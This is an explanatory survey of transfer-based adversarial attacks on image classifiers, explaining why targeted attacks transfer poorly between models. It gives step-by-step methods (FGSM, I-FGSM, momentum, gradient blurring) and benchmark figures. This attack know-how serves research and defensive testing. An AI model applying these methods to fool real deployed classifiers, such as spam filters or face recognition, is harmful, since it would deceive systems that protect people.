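# Transferable targeted adversarial examples for image classifiers: why targeted attacks transfer poorly and which methods help

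## What a transferred adversarial example is and how one is built

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list, such as "washer" or "airplane". An adversarial example is an image altered slightly, often too little for a person to notice, so that the classifier returns a wrong label. The attacker computes the alteration from the internals of a classifier rather than adding random noise. An image computed against one classifier often fools a second one that the attacker has never seen, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is common when any wrong label will do, but much less common when the attacker wants a particular one.

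Attacks that force a particular wrong label are more dangerous because the attacker can choose a harmful error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, noted that an attack meant only to avoid the correct label tends to swap one breed of sled dog for another, which matters little. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes patterned eyeglass frames that made a face recognition system name a chosen wrong person. Transfer adds to the danger because the attacker needs no access to the system under attack. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*, give the example of a spammer who posts a doctored image to get past a spam detector. They also count robustness to such inputs as part of AI safety, since similar flaws could let someone take control of much more powerful systems. Defenders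 therefore build these attacks to find a model's weak points before deploying it.

### What a classifier computes

A colour picture 299 pixels on a side is a list of 268,203 numbers: three colour values per pixel, each between 0 and 255. A neural network passes this list through a stack of layers, and each layer computes new numbers from the output of the layers before it. The values that the intermediate layers produce are the network's features. The last layer produces one raw score per class, the logit $z_c$ for class $c$. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

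$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier returns the first class.

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is, and the usual one is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a class:

$$J(x, c) = -\log p_c(x)$$

In the example, cross-entropy is about 0.41 for the first class and 2.41 for the third. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to lower $J$ for the true class of each training picture. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture instead. Both use the gradient of $J$, but the attacker takes it with respect to the picture. This gradient, written $\nabla_x J$, gives the rate at which $J$ rises as each of the 268,203 input values rises. One backward pass through the network computes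 all of these rates.

### Who knows what

Computing that gradient requires the network's weights. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the victim model's weights and black-box if they don't. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, sort black-box attacks into three kinds. In a score-based attack, the attacker sends images to the victim model and reads the scores it returns. In a decision-based attack, they see only the final label. In a transfer-based attack, they compute the adversarial example on a surrogate model to which they have full access, without querying the victim model, and then try the finished image on the victim model.

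An attacker who can query the victim model enough times can estimate its gradient, or train a copy on its outputs and use the copy as the surrogate. But these methods usually take a great many queries, which Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, considered impractical against real systems. A transfer attack does without queries, so the attacker gets no feedback for correcting an image that fools the surrogate but not the victim.

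An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the target class, the one wrong label chosen in advance. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define targeted transfer as a conditional: given that the surrogate reads the clean image $x$ correctly and assigns the altered image $x'$ to the target class $t$, the victim assigns $x'$ to $t$ as well. The usual score drops the condition. Over $N$ images, the targeted success rate of a victim $f$ is

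$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x'_n) = t_n\right]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the victim's label is the target class and 0 otherwise. The two ways of counting should seldom differ much, because with enough steps a targeted attack almost always succeeds on the surrogate itself.

In *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup*, Liang, Dai and colleagues (2024) assume that the attacker has only one pre-trained classifier to use as the surrogate and no extra training data. Other researchers train a separate network to produce the perturbations, but that requires a dataset, and Liang and colleagues exclude such methods from their comparison.

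### The targeted problem

The attacker wants the surrogate to favour the target class and wants the picture to look unchanged. As a constrained minimisation:

$$\min_{x'} \; J(x', t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The double bars with the infinity sign stand for the largest change to any single colour value. The constraint doesn't limit how many values change, and in practice nearly all of them do. The limit $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. Most papers set it to 16/255, which means that no value may change by more than 16 levels on the scale of 0 to 255. This number goes back to Kurakin and colleagues, who in 2016 tried budgets from 2 to 128 and kept to 16 or less for the rest of their experiments, because people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all. In the 2017 competition, the budget was 4, 8, 12 or 16. Cross-entropy is the default choice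 of $J$, but many targeted attacks now use a loss on the logits instead.

### The iterative sign-gradient attack

Suppose for a moment that the loss were a straight-line function of every input value. The best use of the budget would then be to move each value by the full $\epsilon$ in whichever direction helps, however small its gradient. The loss would change by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradients, which is how changes too small to see add up over a quarter of a million inputs. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In its targeted form,

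$$x' = x - \epsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, t))$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, plus or minus one. The minus sign is there because the attacker wants to lower the loss for the target class. An untargeted attack uses the true class and a plus sign.

Real networks are not straight-line functions, so one large step overshoots. Kurakin and colleagues replaced it with many small ones, and their procedure, now usually called I-FGSM, is still the core of most targeted attacks:

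1. Start from the clean image, $x_0 = x$.
2. Run the current image through the surrogate and compute $\nabla_x J(x_k, t)$.
3. Move every colour value by a small step $\alpha$ against the sign of its gradient.
4. Clip: pull back any value that has left the band of $\pm\epsilon$ around its original, or the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

In one line, $x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_k, t))\}$.

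If a pixel's colour value starts at 120, with a budget of 16/255 and a step of 2/255, it can end anywhere from 104 to 136. Suppose its gradient is positive, so a higher value would raise the loss. The attack lowers the value to 118, then 116, and it reaches 104 after eight steps if the sign never changes. A ninth step in the same direction would give 102 and exceed the budget, so clipping returns the value to 104. If the gradient has changed sign, the ninth step gives 106. A value that starts near the end of the scale has less room to move. For example, one that starts at 5 reaches zero on the third step.

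Clipping is unnecessary if the attacker takes $T$ steps of size $\epsilon/T$, because no value can then leave the band. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that clipping becomes necessary once the step size is chosen freely or the attack begins from a random point near the image, as in the variant called projected gradient descent (PGD). Targeted attacks need clipping. The benchmark of Wang and colleagues uses steps of 1.6/255, with ten steps for an untargeted attack and 300 for a targeted one. A value can use up its whole allowance in ten steps, so most of a targeted run changes the direction of the perturbation rather than increasing its size.

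### Momentum

Taking more steps makes the attack stronger on the surrogate and, without further changes, weaker everywhere else. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, measured this with untargeted attacks built on Inception-v3, a standard network of the time. A single large step fooled the surrogate on 72.3% of images and a second network, Inception-v4, on 28.2%. Ten small steps fooled the surrogate every time, but Inception-v4 on only 22.8%. Their remedy, MI-FGSM, steps along a running total of gradients instead of the latest one:

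$$g_{k+1} = \mu \cdot g_k + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_k, t)}{\|\nabla_x J(x_k, t)\|_1}$$

$$x_{k+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{x_k - \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_{k+1})\}$$

The total starts at $g_0 = 0$. The denominator is the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and dividing by it stops a step with unusually large gradients from dominating the total. The decay factor $\mu$ sets how much of the previous total carries over to each step. With $\mu = 0$, the method is the same as I-FGSM. Dong and colleagues found that transfer peaked at around $\mu = 1$, where the total is the sum of all normalised gradients so far. Suppose the normalised gradients at one pixel are +3, +2 and −1 in arbitrary units. I-FGSM reverses the pixel's direction at the third step, but with $\mu = 1$ the total is still +4, so the pixel keeps changing in the same direction.

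With momentum, the success rate on Inception-v4 rose to 48.8%, while the rate on the surrogate stayed at 100%. Dong and colleagues attribute the gain to the shape of the loss. Two networks draw similar boundaries between classes around a picture, but each also has small odd regions of its own. An attack that follows every local gradient can get stuck in one of these regions, and a steadier direction helps it get past them. They support this by showing that successive steps point in more similar directions with momentum than without. They also suggest that steadier steps produce a larger total change within the same per-pixel limit, and their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

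How much momentum helps depends on the models. Wang and colleagues reran the untargeted comparison with a ResNet-50 surrogate for their 2026 benchmark. I-FGSM fooled the older network VGG-16 on 36.5% of images, MI-FGSM on 57.9%, and the single-step attack on 54.6%. For that pair of models, most of the gain from momentum only made up for what the small steps had lost.

### Blurring the gradient

The translation-invariant method (TI) of Dong and colleagues came two years later and had a different aim, to get past models that their makers had hardened against attack. Such models, they observed, rely on different parts of a picture than ordinary ones do, so a perturbation closely fitted to the regions that matter to the surrogate misses. Their idea was to find one perturbation that works on many slightly shifted copies of the picture at once. Write $T_{ab}$ for a shift by $a$ pixels one way and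 $b$ the other, each between $-r$ and $r$, and give each shift a weight $w_{ab}$. The targeted version of the objective is

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, J(T_{ab}(x'), t)$$

Taken literally this requires $(2r+1)^2$ gradients per step, 225 of them for shifts of up to seven pixels. A shortcut removes nearly all of that work. The gradient of each term is the gradient at the shifted picture, moved back by the same shift. If the network responds almost identically to a picture and to its slightly shifted copy, the gradient at the unshifted picture can stand in for all the others. The sum is then one gradient, copied, shifted and averaged with weights, which is a convolution with a small grid of weights $W$:

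$$\sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\, T_{-a,-b}(\nabla_x J(x', t)) = W * \nabla_x J(x', t)$$

The attacker blurs the gradient before taking its sign. The usual grid of weights is a Gaussian, $W_{ab} \propto \exp(-(a^2+b^2)/2\sigma^2)$ with $\sigma = r/\sqrt{3}$, so a pixel $r$ places from the centre along a row gets about 22% of the centre's weight. Nearby pixels then tend to change in the same direction, which makes the perturbation smooth, while the plain attack's perturbation looks like static.

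To justify the shortcut, Dong and colleagues shifted 1,000 pictures by up to ten pixels and found that the loss of four networks changed only gradually. This tests the loss, but the derivation needs the gradients to agree, so TI's attack results are a better argument for it. Against an Inception-v3 hardened by training on adversarial examples, blurring with a 15×15 grid raised the untargeted success of a momentum attack from 20.5% to 35.8%. Against ordinary networks, they used a smaller 7×7 grid and claimed improvement only "in most cases".

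TI and momentum combine without trouble, since one changes the gradient and the other changes what the attack does with it:

$$g_{k+1} = \mu \cdot g_k + \frac{W * \nabla_x J(x_k, t)}{\|W * \nabla_x J(x_k, t)\|_1}$$

followed by the same signed step and clipping. Much of the later work on targeted transfer keeps this loop and changes what goes into the gradient: the loss, the surrogate, its features, or the picture itself, for instance by random resizing and padding.

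### The test pictures and the networks

Nearly all the results come from one set of 1,000 pictures, now called the ImageNet-compatible dataset. Organisers at Google Brain made it for an attack-and-defence contest at the 2017 NIPS machine-learning conference, because they wanted pictures that no public dataset contained. Kurakin and colleagues report that they labelled new pictures with a classifier pre-trained on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, and then checked the labels by hand. They released these 1,000 for development and kept another 5,000 for the final scoring. Each picture is 299 pixels square and comes with its true class and an assigned target class. With 1,000 pictures, one more success raises the targeted success rate by a tenth of a percentage point.

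*SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing adversarial images on human viewers, rejected the set partly because some of the pictures carry watermarks or already look manipulated. It also objects that an attack counts as a success when the victim model already misclassifies the clean picture. This matters less for targeted attacks, where the model would have to misclassify the clean picture as exactly the assigned class.

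The same few network families recur as surrogates and victims. The first four are CNNs, built on convolutions, which apply one small filter at every position of the picture:

- **VGG** is a plain stack of small convolutions, each layer reading only the one before.
- **ResNet** adds shortcuts that carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output.
- **DenseNet** passes each layer's output to all later layers in the same block.
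- **Inception** runs filters of several sizes side by side and joins the results.
- **Vision transformers** cut the picture into patches and use attention, a learned weighting of how much each patch draws on every other.

The number in names such as ResNet-50, VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 is the layer count, while "v3" in Inception-v3 means version 3. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024) is a typical CNN-only comparison. It uses ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 as surrogates, and its victims include Inception-v3 and VGG-16. Wang and colleagues add four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). In their untargeted tests with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, MI-FGSM fooled ViT on 14.5% of images, about a quarter of its rate on VGG-16.

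## How much less often targeted attacks transfer

In the first large measurement of the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer, about 80% of untargeted adversarial images fooled a second model, but fewer than 2% of targeted ones made it predict the target class. Some newer attacks do much better, and the gap depends on the method, the victim model and the target class.

### The first large measurement

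Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared five ImageNet networks (three ResNets, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, an early Inception network). They randomly selected 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly. For each photograph, they manually chose a target class very different in meaning from the true class, such as "window screen" for a viaduct. They then ran a standard optimiser for 100 steps on one network and tested the resulting image on the other four.

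| Surrogate | Untargeted success on the other four | Targeted success on the other four |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81–89% | 1–2% |
| ResNet-101 | 79–88% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77–82% | 1–4% |
| VGG-16 | 78–95% | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 61–81% | 0–1% |

On average over all twenty pairs, untargeted attacks transferred about 80% of the time and targeted attacks about 1.6%. Both kinds succeeded on the surrogate every time, so the targeted attacks failed only when transferred. Even if an attack counts as successful whenever the target class is among the victim's top five labels, the targeted rate is at most 11% for any pair.

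Liu and colleagues measured perturbation size by root mean square, a kind of average change per colour value. The average was about 23 levels in these tests, which is more than current papers allow, since a budget of 16/255 caps it at 16. Even at about 31 levels, targeted transfer averaged only about 1.5%. Untargeted transfer also needs a sizeable perturbation. With changes of only one or two levels, untargeted images always fooled the surrogate network they were made on but fooled another network at most 16% of the time.

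Targeted images transferred much more often when they were built on four networks at once and tested on the fifth. The targeted success rate rose to between 38% and 46% on the three ResNets, 24% on VGG-16 and 11% on GoogLeNet. These images carried the larger change of about 31 levels, but that change had not helped with one surrogate, so the improvement probably came from the extra surrogates. A ResNet victim always had two other ResNets among the surrogates, which may be why the ResNets were easier to fool. Untargeted images built on four networks fooled the fifth 94% to 100% of the time, with a change of only about 17 levels.

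### The 2017 competition

The 2017 attack competition produced similar findings on more pictures. Kurakin and colleagues include an account by FatFingers, the team that came third in the targeted track. The team used ten networks as surrogates, one at a time, to build targeted images in ten steps, and tested the attacks on many other networks using 1,000 pictures. The attacks generally succeeded on their own surrogates. They lowered accuracy on the other networks, but the share of images that those networks assigned to the target class was "close to zero".

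TSAIL, the team that won both attack tracks, saw no targeted transfer in its own tests. It therefore attacked several widely used public networks directly, which would help against any defence built on the same networks. Its targeted entry scored 0.40 and its untargeted entry 0.78. The targeted score probably overstates transfer, since some defences may have contained the networks TSAIL attacked. Every targeted entry failed on all images against at least one defence, while the best untargeted entry on this measure fooled every defence on at least 34% of images.

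### The gap in a 2026 benchmark

Wang and colleagues ran both untargeted and targeted attacks from the same ResNet-50 surrogate. Untargeted MI-FGSM had success rates of 57.9% on VGG-16 and 14.5% on ViT. The Logit attack, a common targeted baseline that raises the target class's logit directly, had success rates of 22.8% and 2.4% on the same two models. The untargeted rate is about two and a half times the targeted rate on VGG-16 and six times on ViT.

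These two attacks differ in more than their goal. In this benchmark, the Logit attack reached the target class on only 57.2% of images even on its own surrogate, whereas several other targeted attacks came close to 100%. The conditional and unconditional targeted transfer rates, which usually nearly agree, therefore differ here. If every image that succeeded on a victim had also succeeded on the surrogate, the conditional rates would be about 40% on VGG-16 and 4% on ViT.

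The benchmark also allows a closer comparison, because Wang and colleagues ran five attacks in both targeted and untargeted form. All five apply transformations while computing the gradient. The table shows their results and those of the two baselines, in per cent.

| Attack | VGG-16, untargeted | VGG-16, targeted | ViT, untargeted | ViT, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (untargeted) and Logit (targeted) | 57.9 | 22.8 | 14.5 | 2.4 |
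| STM (mixes in a restyled copy) | 90.2 | 14.9 | 56.7 | 3.4 |
| DeCoWA (warps the picture) | 98.7 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 7.2 |
| BSR (shuffles and rotates blocks) | 96.8 | 27.2 | 54.3 | 4.4 |
| OPS (random transformations and perturbations) | 98.8 | 19.7 | 90.6 | 13.0 |
| L2T (learns which transformations to combine) | 95.1 | 80.5 | 63.2 | 41.5 |

Four of the five attacks have success rates about 70 to 80 percentage points lower on VGG-16 when they have to produce the target class. L2T's rate drops by only 15 points, so the pair of models alone doesn't determine the size of the gap. An attack's untargeted success rate is also a poor guide to its targeted rate. OPS has the highest untargeted rate on VGG-16 but the second-lowest targeted rate.

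Subtracting one paper's targeted rate from another's untargeted rate would be unsafe, because rates for similar attacks can differ widely between papers. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Residual Perturbation Attack* (2025), an untargeted momentum attack from a ResNet-50 surrogate fooled ViT on 49.5% of images, more than three times the rate in Wang and colleagues' benchmark.

### Whether the comparison is fair

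An untargeted attack's success rate also includes pictures that the victim misclassifies when clean. The benchmark's tables don't list clean error rates, but the results of the weakest attacks give a rough upper bound. I-FGSM fooled ViT on 7.5% of pictures, so ViT's clean error rate can't be much higher than that unless the perturbation corrected many of its mistakes. MI-FGSM's success rate on ViT was 14.5%, so at least about 7 percentage points are due to the attack itself, which is still roughly three times the Logit attack's 2.4%.

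The same method gives no useful ceiling for VGG-16, because I-FGSM fooled it on 36.5% of pictures. Liu and colleagues report that VGG-16 misclassified 31.7% of ImageNet's standard validation pictures. If it did as badly on the benchmark's pictures, subtracting those errors would reduce MI-FGSM's 57.9% to about 26 points, only slightly more than the Logit attack's 22.8%. The true correction is probably smaller, because the competition's organisers labelled these pictures with a classifier, which favoured ones that networks classify easily. The correction makes almost no difference for the stronger attacks. Even with a clean error rate of 31.7%, BSR must have fooled VGG-16 on at least 95% of the pictures it would otherwise have classified correctly.

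Errors on clean images matter most when the victim is adversarially trained, because that training lowers clean accuracy. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports 75.8% clean accuracy for a standard ResNet-50 and 54.5% for one trained against perturbations of up to 8/255. Most of the adversarially trained networks in *Defense That Attacks* (2025) classify between 61% and 68% of clean images correctly. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the untargeted attacks I-FGSM and MI-FGSM score 39.7% and 40.6% on the adversarially trained victim, which may be little more than the model's ordinary error rate. The targeted Logit attack scores 0.1%. Probably none of these attacks had much effect, despite the large gap between the untargeted and targeted scores.

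All five networks that Liu and colleagues tested classified every clean picture correctly, so errors on clean pictures can't explain the gap they found. They also tested random noise of about the same size as their perturbations, which caused errors on 14% to 33% of the pictures, depending on the network. Part of their 80% untargeted success therefore needed no adversarial direction. Noise of about 14 levels, which is closer to current budgets, caused errors on 6% to 12%. Noise never made any of the five networks predict the target class.

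An untargeted attack is also more likely to succeed by chance. A victim model that assigned one of the 1,000 classes at random would give a wrong label 99.9% of the time and the target class 0.1% of the time. A targeted success rate of 2.4% is therefore 24 times the chance rate, though still of little use to an attacker.

The benchmark gave the targeted attack 300 steps and the untargeted one 10. This favours the targeted attack, but equal numbers would be less fair. In *On Success and Simplicity*, Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found that untargeted attacks reach their best transfer quickly, while targeted attacks keep improving for much longer. Earlier researchers had typically stopped at 20 steps or fewer, when targeted attacks were still improving. For the same reason, FatFingers's ten-step results probably understate what its attacks could have done. More steps are not enough by themselves,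 however. Zhao and colleagues also found that momentum alone did little for targeted transfer, whereas randomly resizing and padding the picture at each step helped substantially.

### What happens when a targeted attack misses

When a targeted image fails to produce the target class, the victim may give either the true label or another wrong one. The targeted success rate counts both as failures, although the image has still fooled the victim in the second case. Gu and colleagues note that some targeted examples remain so similar to the original class that the victim still classifies them correctly. FatFingers saw a drop in accuracy, which shows that other examples do mislead the victim, but into a class other than the target.

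Liu and colleagues' test on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, gives figures for all three outcomes. They sent it 100 targeted images built on VGG-16 and 100 built on four networks, without knowing its model or training data. Clarifai used its own list of labels, so they judged by eye whether its answers were close to the true class or the target. For a picture of a dogsled with the target "rose hip", it returned "cherry", "branch" and "fruit". The table is based on the assumption that answers close to the target are also unrelated to the true class, which should hold because they chose targets far from the true class.

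| Surrogate | Still related to the true class | Unrelated to both | Close to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| Four networks | 24% | 58% | 18% |

The attack built on VGG-16 misled the service on 57% of images, but only about one in 28 of those errors went toward the target. With four surrogates, the attack misled the service on 76% of images, and about one in four of those errors went toward the target. Using more surrogates therefore mainly made the errors more likely to match the target. Comparing targeted errors with all errors on the same images, under the same attack, avoids the problems of unequal steps and different attack methods. The comparison's weakness is the subjective scoring of 100 images per attack.

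Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the 2017 competition, reported a similar result. Randomly rotating and stretching images during the attack sharply reduced targeted success, even on the surrogates, and the networks typically gave some other wrong label instead. Huang left these transformations out of the targeted entry. Zhao and colleagues' later gains from resizing and padding suggest that the problem was the kind of transformation or the number of steps.

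Some attacks that fail to make the target class the top label still get it into the top five. With four surrogates, the held-out ResNet ranked the target class in its top five for 86% to 88% of images, about twice as often as it ranked it first. GoogLeNet ranked it in the top five for 32% and first for 11%.

### The choice of target class

A classifier's logits rank all 1,000 classes for any picture. For a photograph of a sled dog, other dog breeds would usually rank near the top and "airplane" much lower. An attacker who targets another breed has to raise it past only a few classes. A randomly chosen target starts around the middle of the ranking on average, and a target near the bottom is the hardest case.

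In Liu and colleagues' untargeted tests, when an image built on VGG-16 also fooled a second network, the two networks gave the same wrong label in 17% to 23% of cases. That is 15 to 19 of all 100 pictures, depending on the second network. With hand-picked targets and the same surrogate, only one or two of the 100 produced the target class. A specific wrong label can therefore transfer about ten times as often when it isn't chosen in advance. These cases don't count as targeted successes, because the attacker doesn't choose the label, but they suggest that much of the difficulty comes from having to hit a preselected, distant class.

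Zhao and colleagues tested this by choosing target classes that rank low. They argue that the usual, easier targets can't fully show how strong different attacks are and may make comparisons misleading. Two papers' targeted success rates are comparable only if their targets were chosen in the same way. The ImageNet-compatible dataset helps by assigning the targets, although a single success rate over all 1,000 pictures still averages easy targets with hard ones.

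## Why targeted attacks transfer poorly

An iterative targeted attack almost always succeeds on its own surrogate, so when it fails on the victim, some difference between the two models must be responsible. Researchers disagree about which difference matters. One explanation is that the regions each model assigns to each class differ in shape. Other explanations are that the attack exploits quirks of the surrogate, that the two models use different patterns in the image, or that they rely on different parts of it.

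### The geometry of class regions

Every possible picture is a point in a space with one dimension per colour value. A classifier divides this space into regions, one for each class, and the borders between them are its decision boundaries. An untargeted image only has to leave the region of the true class, while a targeted image must land in the region of one particular class. To transfer, it must do so in both models with the same perturbation. The geometric explanation assumes that the boundary around the true class is in similar places across models, but that the other classes beyond it are arranged differently.

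Liu and colleagues mapped the labels that five networks gave to images around one photograph of an anemone fish. The images lay on a plane centred on the clean photograph, with one axis along VGG-16's gradient and the other in a random perpendicular direction. The boundaries around the true class nearly coincided across the networks. Along the gradient, the three ResNets also agreed on the first wrong label, "orange". Farther out, the labels differed from network to network, even among the ResNets.

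The slice also contained very few of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. ResNet-50 produced 9 labels, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 produced 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet produced 21 each. A target chosen in advance would almost certainly be missing. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why a single gradient step, however large, usually fails to produce the target class even on the surrogate.

The slice is less informative about iterative attacks, which recompute the gradient at every step and can leave the slice. These attacks reached the target class on the surrogate every time in the same study, so the target region exists within range. A second plot by Liu and colleagues is more relevant. They built a targeted version of the same photograph on four networks, leaving out ResNet-101, and plotted a slice through it. The four networks' target regions overlapped well, and ResNet-101's had almost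 the same centre but a much smaller area. If this photograph is typical, models share part of the target region, and an attack fails to transfer when it stops in a part that the victim doesn't share.

In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) measured how close different models' decision boundaries are on simpler tasks, including classifying MNIST handwritten digits. They moved each digit in a straight line until a network changed its label, and compared the distances for two networks. In the direction of an untargeted attack, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 units away on average, and the two networks' boundaries were 0.32 units apart. The attacks moved each digit by up to 5 units, usually enough to cross both boundaries. In random directions and in directions toward real digits of another class, the boundaries were also closer to each other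 than to the digit for most pairs of models.

They also estimated how many independent directions lead out of the true class. Suppose the loss $J$ must rise by $\gamma$ before the label changes, and the attack may move the picture a distance $\epsilon$. If the loss were a straight-line function, a direction would work whenever the cosine of its angle with the gradient was at least $\alpha$. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions can't add up to more than 1, so the largest possible number of working directions is

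$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, d\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\epsilon \, \|\nabla_x J\|_2}$$

where $d$ is the number of input values. A required cosine of 0.15 leaves room for 44 directions, and a required cosine of 0.5 for only 4.

For two simple networks without convolutions, Tramèr and colleagues found about 44 perpendicular directions per digit that fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of them also fooled the victim. For two CNNs, the numbers were about 15 and 2. These attacks were all untargeted, but the formula suggests that targeted attacks have fewer working directions. Reaching a distant class should take a larger change in the loss than leaving the true class, which makes $\alpha$ higher. If only a few directions work on the surrogate, there may be none that also work on the victim.

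If the geometric explanation is right, a targeted attack should transfer better when it moves the image well past the surrogate's boundary into the target region, as a loss can do by raising the target's logit even after the surrogate's label has changed. Attacking several surrogates at once should also help, because it moves the image into a target region that they share.

### Whether boundary similarity can explain the gap

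*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) reports two objections to the idea that attacks transfer because models have similar decision boundaries. First, two models with identical boundaries would give every image the same label, so targeted attacks would transfer as often as untargeted ones. In practice, they transfer less often. Second, similarity is symmetrical, so swapping the surrogate and the victim shouldn't change the success rate, but it does.

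The first objection refutes only a crude form of the geometric explanation. It shows that the two models must disagree about some boundaries, which the explanation already assumes. *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022) states the more careful version, in which the boundaries of the original class align well across models while the regions of other classes are very different.

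Adversarial images sometimes transfer much better in one direction between two models than in the other. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018), a comparison of 18 ImageNet models, found that images built on VGG-16 transferred well to Inception-v2, while images built on Inception-v2 transferred poorly to VGG. The difference can be even larger for targeted attacks. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) combined the Logit attack with momentum, blurred gradients and random resizing. This combination had a targeted success rate of 61.9% from ResNet-50 to VGG-16, but only 10.6% from VGG-16 to ResNet-50.

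Attacks can transfer better from one model to another than in reverse, even when the models have similar decision boundaries. Suppose one model's boundary lies 3 units from an image and another's lies 2 units away in the same direction. An image moved just past 3 units fools both models, while one moved just past 2 fools only the second. The gap between the boundaries is one unit either way, so boundary similarity can't predict a success rate by itself. Swapping the models also changes whose gradients the attacker follows, and therefore which images they build.

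Katzir and Elovici reject the objection. They argue that boundaries alone determine whether a single adversarial image transfers, because it transfers if one of the victim's boundaries separates it from the clean image. This holds for any classifier because it restates what a change of label means, so it can't explain why targeted images miss the target class. Their account of what shapes the boundaries is more useful. They argue that where training images are sparse, training hardly corrects the network's random starting weights, so the boundary's position is largely random. This could explain why models disagree about where the regions of wrong classes lie around an image.

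Their experiments fit this account. They trained 101 copies of VGG-19 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and varied only the starting weights. They built 10,000 adversarial images on one copy, the surrogate, and tested them on the other 100. On average, an image fooled 36% of the copies and made 23% give the same wrong label as the surrogate. Even models with the same design and training data therefore often give different wrong labels to the same image.

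Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues studied this disagreement in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2021). They used only images that both models classified correctly when clean, and only attacks that fooled the surrogate. They counted how often the victim kept the true label, made the same mistake as the surrogate or made a different mistake. When the victim was fooled, it usually made the same mistake, so boundaries between wrong classes can also be similar. But with single-step targeted attacks on STL-10, another ten-class dataset, different mistakes still made up about 20% of cases, even when the two models had the same architecture and starting weights. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes but did not reduce the number of different ones.

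Two fooled networks are more likely to assign the same wrong label when there are ten classes than when there are 1,000, because only nine wrong labels are possible. In Liu and colleagues' ImageNet tests, when an untargeted adversarial image built on VGG-16 fooled a second network, both networks assigned the same wrong label only about a fifth of the time. The disagreement required by the geometric explanation is therefore probably much greater on ImageNet than in the ten-class tests.

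### Overfitting to the surrogate

Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, compare a failed transfer to overfitting, in which a model learns accidental details of its training data and then does badly on new data. The perturbation corresponds to the model's weights, the surrogate to the training data and the victim to the test data. The argument assumes that the surrogate responds to some patterns that also affect other models and to others that affect only the surrogate. Both kinds lower the attacker's loss, and nothing in the loss favours the shared ones, so the finished perturbation may consist largely of patterns that have no effect on the victim.

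Several findings support these premises. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) suggests that the better a method fools the network it was run on, the worse its images may transfer. Dong and colleagues later saw the same pattern when they compared attacks that take ten small steps with attacks that take one large step. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular for most pictures, so a step that helps greatly on the surrogate may do almost nothing on the victim. In their plot for an anemone fish image, VGG-16's true-class region also has a small hole where VGG-16 gives a wrong label and the other networks don't, so an attack that ends there fools only VGG-16.

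Katzir and Elovici tested how much targeted transfer depends on the particular surrogate. They built matching sets of adversarial images on two copies of VGG-19 that differed only in their starting weights. After they excluded images that fooled no victim, the two surrogates led to the same targeted outcome in only 14% of cases. Much of what the attack exploited must have depended on the surrogate's random starting weights.

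Ma and colleagues tried to remove such peculiarities by briefly retraining the surrogate to imitate the output probabilities of a second network. Attacks from the retrained surrogate transferred better. In one example they plotted, the original attack had ended on a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss that the victim didn't have, while the new one ended in a flatter region. On ResNet-50, retraining reduced the average gradient size at attacked pictures from 0.453 to 0.171. These attacks were untargeted, with a budget of only 4/255. Retraining also made the surrogate both smoother and more like another network, and either change could have caused the improvement.

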